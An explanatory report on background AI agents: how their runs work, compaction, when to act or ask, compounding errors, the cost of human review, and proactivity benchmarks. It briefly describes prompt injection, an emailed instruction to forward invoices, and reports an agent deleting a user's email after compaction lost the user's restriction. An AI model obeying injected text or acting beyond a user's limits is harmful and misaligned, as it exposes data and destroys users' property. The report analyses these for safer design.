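# Background AI agents: how reliable they are when nobody prompts them, and what narrow tasks and human approval add

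## What a background agent is and how one run works

A background AI agent is an AI system that works on a person's email, calendar, files or accounts without a new request for each run. It might summarize the inbox every morning at seven, file receipts as they arrive, or check the person's accounts for problems nobody has mentioned. The large AI companies released such agents to ordinary subscribers in 2025 and 2026.

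The usual advice for background agents is to start with narrow, low-stakes tasks and to require human approval for consequential actions, meaning those that are hard to undo, cost money, expose private data or affect other people. Limiting an agent to narrow tasks gives up much of what makes it attractive, and approval works only if a person is there and reads what they approve. How much either measure helps depends on where in a run the errors arise.

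### From a language model to an agent

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as "search the inbox" or "create a calendar event". The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which names one tool and the details that tool needs. The program carries out the tool call, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) similarly described that product as ChatGPT "choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills" to complete a task on its own computer.

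Between calls, the model retains only what the program puts in the text. The program also carries out the actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so it can withhold a tool entirely. This is a much firmer limit than asking the model not to use the tool.

The original ChatGPT agent still needed a user's request to start. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that a drawback of chat is that users have to give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do, and she offered agents as the solution. A background agent uses the same loop as ChatGPT agent but starts without waiting for a request.

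### Three ways a run can start

A scheduled run starts at a set time. A common example is a seven o'clock email digest. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, paying users can repeat a task as often as once an hour and free users once a day.

An event-triggered run starts in response to an outside event. For example, an email arrives from a child's school, and the agent adds the date of the parents' evening to the calendar. ChatGPT's version responds to new Gmail messages (which the user can filter by sender or subject), new messages in the workplace chat service Slack, and activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI caps these runs at 30 an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks, and may group several events together. An event can also feed into an existing conversation. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes one that receives new messages from a Slack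 channel and continues its work when they arrive.

In a self-initiated run, the agent itself looks for something useful to do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that finds, without being asked to track television prices, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The agent checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

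Self-initiated runs differ from scheduled ones in who chose the goal. Timing is a poor way to tell them apart, because a clock often starts self-initiated runs too. The difference can be small. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, starts its model every 30 minutes by default and directs it to a file called HEARTBEAT.md, where the user can keep a short checklist. If the checklist says to look for urgent unread email, the run is an ordinary scheduled one. If the file is missing, the run still happens and "the model decides what to do". If the file exists but is empty, the program skips the run. A user who deletes the file to stop the checks therefore gets an open-ended agent that runs just as often.

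The first set-up is close to a constrained task, which has a fixed goal, few tools, limited data and a result that is easy to check. The second has no fixed goal.

### One morning digest, step by step

Suppose that three weeks ago a user wrote: "Every weekday at seven, summarize my new email. Put anything I must answer today at the top. Draft replies to meeting requests, but ask me before sending." This is a standing instruction, which the user gives once and expects the agent to follow in every later run. Products differ in the details, but a run goes roughly like this.

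A scheduler triggers the run at seven, but the trigger can fail. ChatGPT may pause a task that has been inactive, and it pauses a task when the user deletes its conversation. OpenClaw lets users restrict wake-ups to certain hours. If a user enters the same start and end time, perhaps meaning "all day", the window has zero length and the agent never wakes.

**Loading the instruction and memory.** The program now combines the standing instruction, saved notes about the user, the date and the list of tools into the text it gives the model. Some of this text may be out of date or refer to things the agent cannot reach. For example, the instruction may mention a colleague who has since left. In ChatGPT, a task created inside a project (a folder of related chats and files) cannot open the files stored there, so it cannot follow an instruction such as "use the client list in this project".

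**Reading the inbox.** The model calls a tool that returns the new messages, and their text is added to the same stream of text as the user's instruction. This allows prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in an email, page or file for an instruction from its user. A stranger can email "forward the last ten invoices to this address", and nothing in the basic loop prevents the model from making the matching tool call.

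**Choosing what matters.** The user asked for "anything I must answer today", but few emails are marked that way. The agent may rank a newsletter with "URGENT" in the subject line above a landlord's friendly note with a deadline in its fourth paragraph. The newsletter is then a false alarm, which the user can see and complain about. Leaving out the landlord's note is a worse error, because the user does not see what is missing from the digest.

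**Writing the summary.** Small factual errors enter at this step. For example, if an email sent yesterday evening mentions a meeting "tomorrow" and the digest repeats the word, the user will read at seven this morning that today's meeting is tomorrow.

The agent has drafted a reply to a meeting request, and the instruction sets a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves, edits or refuses the next action. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks may likewise need approval to send a message or change outside data, and they pause until the user reviews the action. If the user is unavailable, the task may stay paused until after the meeting.

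**Reporting.** The program delivers the digest, or sends nothing if there is nothing to report. OpenClaw has the model reply with a set phrase when all is well, and the program hides any reply that begins or ends with that phrase and has no more than 300 other characters. A two-sentence warning would therefore be hidden if the model mistakenly attached the phrase to it. New users may also be surprised that, under OpenClaw's default delivery setting, the run happens but no message goes out.

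**The agent saves notes for the next run.** It records which messages it covered, which drafts await approval and perhaps what it has learned about the user's preferences. If it records a reply as sent when the draft is still waiting, the next run won't follow up. OpenClaw guards against one version of this error by updating a check's "last done" time only after the run has finished its normal reply.

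### What changes when nobody is watching

In a chat, the user reads each answer within seconds and rewords the question if the answer is off. A background agent lacks this check, because the user sees at most the end product, and on many days not even that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents an agent that sends a short brief each morning and for the rest of the day writes "only when something needs your attention". This spares the user interruptions, but it also makes a broken mailbox connection look the same as an afternoon when nothing needed attention. OpenAI tells users whose event-triggered task has stopped responding to check for a pause, a pending approval or a lapsed app connection, but users will only check if they suspect that the task should have run.

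A background agent may also be following an instruction that is weeks old, whereas a chat request is usually seconds old and reflects what the person wants now. The job, the project or the user's patience may have changed since the instruction was written. Sometimes the user never wrote one. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may automatically create a weekly update task, and this happens often enough that OpenAI explains why users might receive an update they did not create.

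A background agent can also repeat its mistakes. Some are one-off slips, like a mistake in a chat, that the next run may not repeat. Others are in the standing instruction or the saved notes, and these recur in every run until someone finds them. In a weekday digest, a bad rule has 15 chances to do harm in three weeks. At OpenClaw's default interval, a bad rule has 48 chances a day and 336 a week. A single edit fixes such a fault, but finding it can take a long time, because a digest that leaves out every message from one sender looks normal and the user may not notice the omission until that sender calls.

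The harm from that delay depends on what the agent did in the meantime. Fifteen slightly wrong summaries are a nuisance, but fifteen wrong replies will already have reached other people. Narrow tasks with easily checked results and low stakes help because mistakes are found sooner and do less damage until then. Human approval changes only the acting step. The agent still reads and chooses on its own, so an approval check can't catch the landlord's deadline if the agent never brought it up.

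### Memory, context limits and compaction

The model retains nothing by itself, so everything it needs to consider must fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. Engineers measure this in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than an English word. Windows have grown large; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in February 2026 with a million-token window in beta. But an agent that runs in one continuing conversation adds to it with every wake-up and every email it reads, possibly for months.

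Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, written for the company's Hermes agent, compares the two basic designs for a background agent. The agent can wake up inside the current conversation, with its full history, or a scheduled job can start a fresh, isolated session each time. According to OpenClaw, a wake-up with full history uses about 100,000 tokens, while a fresh session that loads little besides the checklist uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 wake-ups a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens compared with 100,000 to 240,000, and the operator pays for them even on days when nothing needs attention.

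The cheaper design starts each run in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. If the user typed "stop drafting replies to my landlord" at noon, the next morning's session will not contain that sentence unless it was added to the instruction or the saved notes. The more expensive design keeps the remark in the session, along with many finished tasks that the model may take up again. OpenClaw's default prompt for wake-ups now tells the model to follow the checklist strictly and not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". An earlier version, in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) from January, was much looser. It asked the model to consider outstanding tasks and to check up on the user occasionally during the day. The change moves the default toward a constrained task. It looks like a response to agents that kept returning to old work, though that is a guess.

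Memory in these products is a store of notes kept outside the conversation, and the program loads entries from it into the text the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory changed in July 2026 from one daily summary to separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Since August, users can edit or delete each entry, and topics such as health stay out of memory unless the user opts in. For a background agent, these changes matter beyond privacy, because a wrong note carries over into every later run and a list of entries lets the user find it.

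When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, many systems make room through compaction. The program has a model summarize the earlier messages, then replaces them with the summary. Anthropic added this to Claude's chats in November 2025 so that long conversations would stop running into length errors.

A summary leaves out details, and its writer cannot be sure which ones will matter later. Suppose a user opens a long session with "suggest what I could delete, but delete nothing until I say so". Many emails later, the program compacts the conversation into a summary, and the first message becomes "the user wants help cleaning up the inbox". A model that faithfully follows the summary may then start deleting emails. Compaction played a decisive part in a widely reported accident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's email.

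Keeping the restriction in a standing instruction that the program reloads for each run protects it from compaction, but the model still has to obey it. Removing the delete tool works even if the model disobeys the instruction. OpenAI has done something similar with its dots agents, whose connections to the user's apps are read-only during runs they start themselves.

Because of context limits, a background run can also disrupt the user's main conversation. To save money, some OpenClaw users run the wake-ups on a smaller model, with a context window of perhaps 32,000 tokens. If a wake-up leaves the main conversation on the smaller model, the user's next message can fail because the history no longer fits in the window.

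### From LookOut to dots and Duet

The idea is older than language models. In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft Research built LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. Opening a message triggered LookOut to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. Based on that estimate and the costs and benefits of acting, it waited, asked the user or went ahead. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* reports that the classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut interpreted "tomorrow" relative to the date the sender wrote the message. If it could not determine a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user. The user was at the screen and could correct a poor guess immediately, whereas most of LookOut's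 successors work without a person present.

OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025. In September 2025 it added Pulse, which did research overnight without the user having to name a topic and delivered visual summaries in the morning. Pulse drew on past chats, saved memories and feedback, as well as Gmail and Google Calendar if the user switched this on. Platformer reproduced a sample card that offered a traveler a guide to Heathrow and some ideas for dinner.

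Pulse lasted nine months. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Pulse within 14 days and directed users to scheduled tasks. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT Pulse* that proactive features had proved most useful when they were personal, led to action and let the user steer. The replacement prompt it suggested asks for daily suggestions based on past chats and emails. This leaves the model nearly as much choice as Pulse did, although the user now writes the instructions instead of the agent picking the topics.

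Meanwhile, other agents had begun to run on a schedule. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its Chrome browser extension in November 2025 and to Cowork, its agent for office work, in February 2026. From July, when Cowork expanded to the web and phones, those tasks could run while all the user's devices were offline. OpenClaw, then named Clawdbot, had its half-hourly wake-ups by early January 2026. Claude Tag, an agent that joins a company's Slack channels, launched in June. According to Quartz (2026), it monitors the channels, acts on its own and builds a lasting memory of what people write there.

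Self-initiated agents reached consumers in autumn 2026. Meta released its personal agent Muse in the United States on September 8, and OpenAI launched dots on September 29. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each dot works on its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps, and looks for ways to help when it has no assigned task. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent found the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. One success picked from a launch event does not measure reliability, but it shows that the makers want agents to do useful things that users have not thought to request.

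Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21 to US Pro and Max subscribers, by waitlist. According to DoNews' Chinese-language report *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*, Muse runs about every 30 minutes and Duet only every few hours, because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. Duet may therefore alert a user too late to an email that needs an answer within the hour.

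OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the company limited the launch of dots because of the computing power the feature takes. He added that starting small would show the company and its users how people use it. Efficiency gains then allowed a wider release. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. It now enables them by default for companies on ChatGPT Enterprise.

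## When to act, ask or stay silent: the arithmetic

A background agent has to guess what the user wants. It can err by doing something the user didn't want or by not doing something the user would have welcomed. In 1999 Horvitz worked out how an agent can weigh these two errors against each other, and researchers who design agents still start from that method.

### From a probability to a decision

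LookOut started from the probability p that the user wanted help with scheduling. Horvitz had it choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. In the simplest case the agent can only act or stay silent. Let silence be worth 0, let a wanted action be worth B, and let an unwanted one cost C. Acting then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C, which is above zero when

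p > C / (B + C)

If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent should act only when p is above 0.9. Silence can also do harm, as when nobody mentions the landlord's deadline. That harm counts toward B and lowers the threshold.

The agent can also ask first. If the user doesn't want the action, the question is a nuisance, but usually a much smaller one than the action itself. If the user does want it, asking is worth slightly less than acting right away, because the user has to answer.

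Suppose the agent could accept a client's invitation on the user's behalf, and let p be the probability that the user wants the meeting. Accepting is worth +1 if the user wants it and −9 if not, since backing out would be awkward. Asking is worth +0.8 or −0.2 in the same two cases, and silence is worth 0. The expected value of asking is 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p), or p − 0.2, so asking beats silence once p exceeds 0.2. The expected value of accepting is p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, which is higher than that of asking only when p exceeds about 0.978, so the agent should ask when p is between those two thresholds.

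Now suppose the action is a tentative calendar entry that only the user sees. A mistake can be undone and carries a penalty of 1 instead of 9. The expected value of acting becomes 2p − 1, and the agent may act without asking once p exceeds 0.8.

| Probability that the user wants it | Stay silent | Ask | Act, if a mistake costs 9 | Act, if a mistake costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −8.0 | −0.80 |
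| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

If the probability that the user wants each action is 0.95, the agent should ask about the client's invitation but add the calendar entry without asking. It can add the entry, which is reversible, with up to a 20% chance that the user doesn't want it, but the limit for the irreversible invitation is only 2.2%, a ninefold difference. This is the best theoretical case for starting with low-stakes tasks, though it assumes that somebody notices the mistake in time. If an agent wrongly archives an email, for example, the user can undo it only if they go looking for the email.

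Being able to ask also makes the agent more cautious. If it couldn't ask, it would accept the client's invitation from p = 0.9 upward. When it can ask, it accepts only above 0.978, because between 0.9 and 0.978 accepting is better than doing nothing but asking is better still.

### Where the values and the probability come from

The values of the outcomes change with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, while a rushed user loses more when the agent does nothing. LookOut let users set the outcome values themselves or set the two thresholds directly. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want the help.

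A background agent's question may wait for hours, which makes asking less useful. Suppose the delay cuts the value of asking about a wanted action from 0.8 to 0.3. The agent should then ask when its confidence that the user wants the action is between 0.4 and 0.926, rather than between 0.2 and 0.978. Because the user is away, the agent stays silent more often and also acts without permission more often. A user who finds it unacceptable for the agent to act without permission needs a checkpoint that applies however confident the agent is.

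Several designs from 2026 add detail to parts that the 1999 version left simple. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) lets the agent notify, question, draft or stay silent, with a penalty for interrupting that depends on the developer and the phase of the work. *PRISM* (2026), which covers proactive assistants, separates the chance that the user needs help from the chance that the user would accept it. If a needless offer and a missed need are equally bad, an agent that is certain of the need should speak when acceptance is more than 50% likely. If the need is only 50% likely, acceptance has to be at least 67% likely.

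An agent can also search for the answer itself before asking anyone. In a worked example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

Nobody knows in advance how much an interruption will bother a particular user, since people differ in how much they mind, for example, a question at dinner. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore reports how well an agent does its task separately from how much attention it demands, and calculates how much weight a user would have to give attention for two agents to score equally. Users who give it more weight than that are better off with the agent that asks less.

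A single confidence threshold for all of an agent's actions is a poor substitute for this kind of reasoning. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's rule as a special case. It finds that a fixed threshold on the probability that the user has a need is guaranteed to be best only under restrictive conditions, roughly when nothing else about the actions varies. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 would suit the calendar entry but be far too low for the client's invitation.

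This arithmetic depends on p being accurate. If an agent estimates p at 0.98 but users want such actions only 90% of the time, accepting invitations is worth nothing on average, while asking would have been worth 0.7 each time. LookOut had a classifier trained to estimate p, but an agent that lets a language model choose the next tool call never computes p, so there is no estimate to check against what users wanted.

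### Rare needs and false alarms

The probability is easiest to get wrong when the agent is looking for something rare. Suppose 2 of every 100 emails are urgent, and the agent flags 95% of urgent emails and 5% of the others. In every 100 emails, it will flag on average 1.9 urgent ones (95% of 2) and 4.9 ordinary ones (5% of 98). Only about 28% of its alerts (1.9 of 6.8) are right, although it classifies 95% of each kind of email correctly.

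With the values used above, an alert that is 28% likely to be right is barely worth showing as a question, with an expected value of 0.08. Replying to the email automatically would have an expected value of −6.2. The same detector can therefore be accurate enough for a digest but far too inaccurate to trigger actions.

Detecting more of the urgent emails would barely raise the share of alerts that are right. If the agent caught every urgent email, that share would be 29%. It depends mainly on how often the agent flags ordinary emails by mistake. That rate is 5%, and it would have to fall to about 1.9% for half of all alerts to be right.

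The user can get a similar gain by narrowing the task. Suppose the agent watches only mail from the landlord, the school and one client, and 20 of every 100 such messages need an answer that day. The same detector now produces 19 correct alerts and 4 false ones, so 83% of its alerts are correct. However, the user gets no alert about urgent messages from anyone else.

Half of LookOut's training data was relevant to the calendar, surely a far larger share than in a normal inbox. Suppose a classifier trained on such a mix gives a message a 90% chance of being relevant. If only 5% of the user's real mail is relevant, the correct figure is about 32%. In the example above, that is high enough to justify asking the user but far too low to justify acting. LookOut kept collecting messages as its user worked and could retrain on them, which should make its estimates fit that person's actual mail better.

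Self-initiated runs make false alarms more likely because the agent frequently checks for many rare things at once. At OpenClaw's default of 48 wake-ups a day, even a 1% chance of a false alarm per wake-up means an average of more than three a week.

### How small errors add up

Deciding well is only part of a run. The agent also has to carry out every step correctly, and small error rates accumulate. If a task needs N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all succeed is p multiplied by itself N times:

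P(all steps succeed) = p^N

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even at 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1% per step, moves that point to 693 steps. Constraining a task to fewer steps also helps, since five steps at 99% each are completed without error 95% of the time.

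Failures also add up over repeated runs. A daily job that is right 99% of the time fails an average of 3.65 times a year, and a job that runs every half hour at the same rate fails about 175 times. These averages hold whether or not the failures are independent, but independence affects how the failures are spread over time. If each day's result is independent, the daily job has less than a 3% chance of getting through the year without a failure. If the failures come from one stale instruction, the user may have several good years and then a bad fortnight. Later sections cover measured consistency, which is how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at the same task.

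The formula for a multi-step run needs two stronger assumptions, both stated in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Every step must be equally likely to succeed regardless of the others, and the agent must never correct itself, so that a single error makes the task fail. The paper then finds both assumptions false for language models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

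### One error brings others

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They also had labels for every step in the first two fields.

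Errors came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong step. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

When errors cluster, more runs finish without any, but the runs that do go wrong contain more errors on average. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, the software engineering figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 37% of twenty-step runs would be error-free. With clustering, about 53% are error-free.

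Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends largely on feedback. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Software engineering agents overlooked their own error in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message revealed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed a problem but solved the task only 19% of the time. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake on their own in about one run in seven.

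An agent that works on email probably has more in common with the computer-use agents, because no test fails when it misreads "tomorrow" or leaves out the landlord. An immediate, reliable outside check, such as a total that must match the invoice, should therefore help it more than a request to be careful. This is an extrapolation, since Rahman and colleagues studied no email or calendar tasks. If it holds, it is another reason to prefer constrained tasks.

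In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a user who reads only the final message will usually see nothing wrong.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a version of the simple formula that doesn't require counting steps. It assumes that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Survival analysts call this risk the hazard. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each takes a human. Ord showed that a constant hazard fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve did. If the hazard is constant, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling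 the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

Under the half-life model, tasks must be about a third as long for an agent to succeed 80% of the time as for it to succeed 50% of the time. They must be about a seventh as long for 90% success, a seventieth for 99% and a seven-hundredth for 99.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's data at the time, reached 50% on 59-minute tasks. The half-life model predicts that it would reach 80% on 19-minute tasks, but it did so on 15-minute tasks.

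Suppose a morning digest takes a person ten minutes. To get it right 99% of the time, an agent would need a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of more than eleven hours. A background agent needs to be reliable on short tasks every day, which is very different from succeeding on long tasks half the time. METR's tasks are not digests, however, and Ord cautioned that nobody knew whether the pattern held for other kinds of tasks.

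In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis that agents have a constant hazard rate. A colleague had fitted the same kind of data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter k is 1 when the hazard rate is constant and less than 1 when it falls over time. k was about 0.6 for every model and about 0.37 for humans. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that agents do better on long tasks than a half-life implies and worse on short ones.

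That is bad news for a background agent, because its tasks are mostly short. If k is 0.6, an agent would need a 50% point of more than 190 hours to complete the ten-minute digest 99% of the time. But METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and it puts the task length at 99% success about twenty times higher. Ord called the 99% figures "deeply uncertain", which looks right because the curves nearly agree in the middle, where the data is, but diverge at the 99% level that matters here.

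Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind cannot show that an agent's risk falls during a task. If half the tasks in a test have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have one of ten hours, overall success drops to 47% for one-hour tasks, but only to 44% for two-hour tasks. The risk is constant within every task, but it appears to fall because few of the hard tasks remain among the successes. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the fitted shape parameter was 0.53, well below 1 and even lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

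Repeating each task helps test whether the hazard is constant within tasks. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no reliable sign of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard.

Even this assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. In a replication, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task stopped at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of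 numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect at greater lengths.

When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, errors fell back to the level of a short task. This suggests splitting a background agent's work into short runs with small inputs and checking the result of each run, since a wrong result would carry over into the next one. The evidence comes from two small models doing arithmetic, so it supports the idea but can't be used to estimate how much splitting the work would help an agent that handles email.

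Other measurements differ on whether agents do worse on long tasks than a constant rate of independent errors would predict. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which the study interprets as a rising hazard. But these averages include steps that followed an earlier error, so they could fall without any increase in the risk of a first mistake. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would give 33%. The paper attributes the gap to errors that persist from step to step. Clustering alone is a doubtful explanation, because with the same error rate per step it produces more error-free runs, as the calculation above shows. Each step may instead be harder in longer tasks, as in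 Zhao's experiments. The ten models in *Beyond pass@1* averaged 50.5% on the long tasks, better than the roughly 34% that independent errors would give, based on their average of 76.3% on short ones.

p^N shows why a few percent in per-step reliability matters, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent. No one has established whether the risk of failure at each step rises or falls as a run goes on. The advice to keep tasks short holds either way, because a shorter task has fewer places to fail and gives the agent less to read.

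### What a checkpoint catches, and when it pays

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 2, while one who catches 20% leaves 8. In the second case, human approval prevents very few errors even though a person reviews every action. Experiments covered later in this report measure how many errors real reviewers catch.

Both reviewers also have to look at the 990 actions that were fine. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take 8 hours and 20 minutes. The careful reviewer spends about an hour per error caught, and the careless one more than four hours. Reviewing everything makes sense only if an average error takes longer to fix than to catch.

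Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the general condition. Let q be the probability that an item is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the item at once has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is better only when

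q < 1 − r − c/L

Review is worthwhile when the chance that it removes an error, multiplied by the damage the error would do, exceeds the time it takes. If 1% of actions are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, each review has a 0.8% chance of removing one. A 30-second review is then worthwhile only if an error would do damage equivalent to more than 62.5 minutes of the reviewer's time. A payment to the wrong account far exceeds that threshold, but a mislabeled newsletter doesn't come close.

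Reviewers also refuse good actions. If the careful reviewer refuses 1% of the 990 good actions, it blocks about 10 good actions to stop 8 bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad action does compared with blocking a good one. In an environmental case study, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) put the break-even accuracy of a reviewer at about 93%. As the agent improves, its reviewer must be more accurate to add anything.

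*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that software has already reached this point. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and automated reviewers now catch more and more of the errors that once justified that time. The paper bases its argument on this trend and does not measure the crossover. Software also has many automatic tests, while an email to a client has none, and nobody can take it back once the client has read it.

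Reviewing only irreversible actions takes far less time than reviewing every action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. If 8 actions in 1,000 are irreversible, checking only those takes 4 minutes at 30 seconds each, while checking all 1,000 takes more than 8 hours. The shorter review will miss nearly all the errors if they are spread evenly across actions, but the errors it misses can be undone. Almost half of the sampled tool calls came from software engineering, and an agent that answers mail will surely take a higher share of irreversible actions.

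This requires the program to recognize consequential actions. Of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found in their runs, 75% were irreversible, and a simple search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of them. Those agents could run any command in a terminal, where deleting a temporary file looks much like deleting the only copy of an experiment. An email agent is easier to control because "send" and "delete" can be separate tools, and the program can put a checkpoint on each without judging what the message means.

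Some harmless-looking actions may be worth checking too. If unreviewed errors feed into later work, as a wrong note in an agent's memory does, the damage per error grows with the share of work nobody checks. In a model of this effect, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that a person should still review about a fifth of actions even when the direct harm from an average unreviewed action is only a third of the cost of a review. The exact share depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread, so the more useful result is that spot checks on low-harm actions can be worthwhile when reviewing all of them isn't.

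*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when users can stop checking an agent's drafts. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking stops saving time once fewer than about 0.85% of the drafts are wrong. Until then, a person who checks sensibly gets faster work from a better model but no fewer errors, because they spend less time checking as the model improves.

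In this model, someone who thinks a very error-prone agent is ten times as reliable as it really is saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the time lost to missed errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures. When told that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

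To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the user would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. For a daily digest, that would take almost a year, and the result would apply only to that kind of task.

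## Benchmarks of unprompted help: finding the right need at the right time

When an agent starts a run on its own, the tester has no user request to compare the result with and must first decide what the agent should have done, if anything. To help unprompted, the agent must notice a need, choose when to act and what to do, carry out the action, and hold back when the user needs nothing. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, cover only some of these abilities.

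Precision is the share of an agent's interventions that the user wanted. Recall is the share of the user's needs that the agent met. The email detector in the previous section had a recall of 95% and a precision of 28%. F1 combines the two into one number, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 is 0.43. F1 doesn't count the times an agent correctly stays silent, so an agent that always speaks can still score well. If half of all moments call for help, an agent that speaks at every moment has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. To judge restraint, readers also need to know how often the agent speaks when no help is needed. Papers seldom report this rate, but readers can often calculate it from the figures that are reported.

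### Knowing when to speak

Much of this research starts from *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which recorded what people did on their computers while coding, writing and handling everyday tasks. The test set has 233 of these events. After each one, a model had to suggest a task or stay silent, and a second model, trained on human annotators' verdicts, decided whether the user would have accepted.

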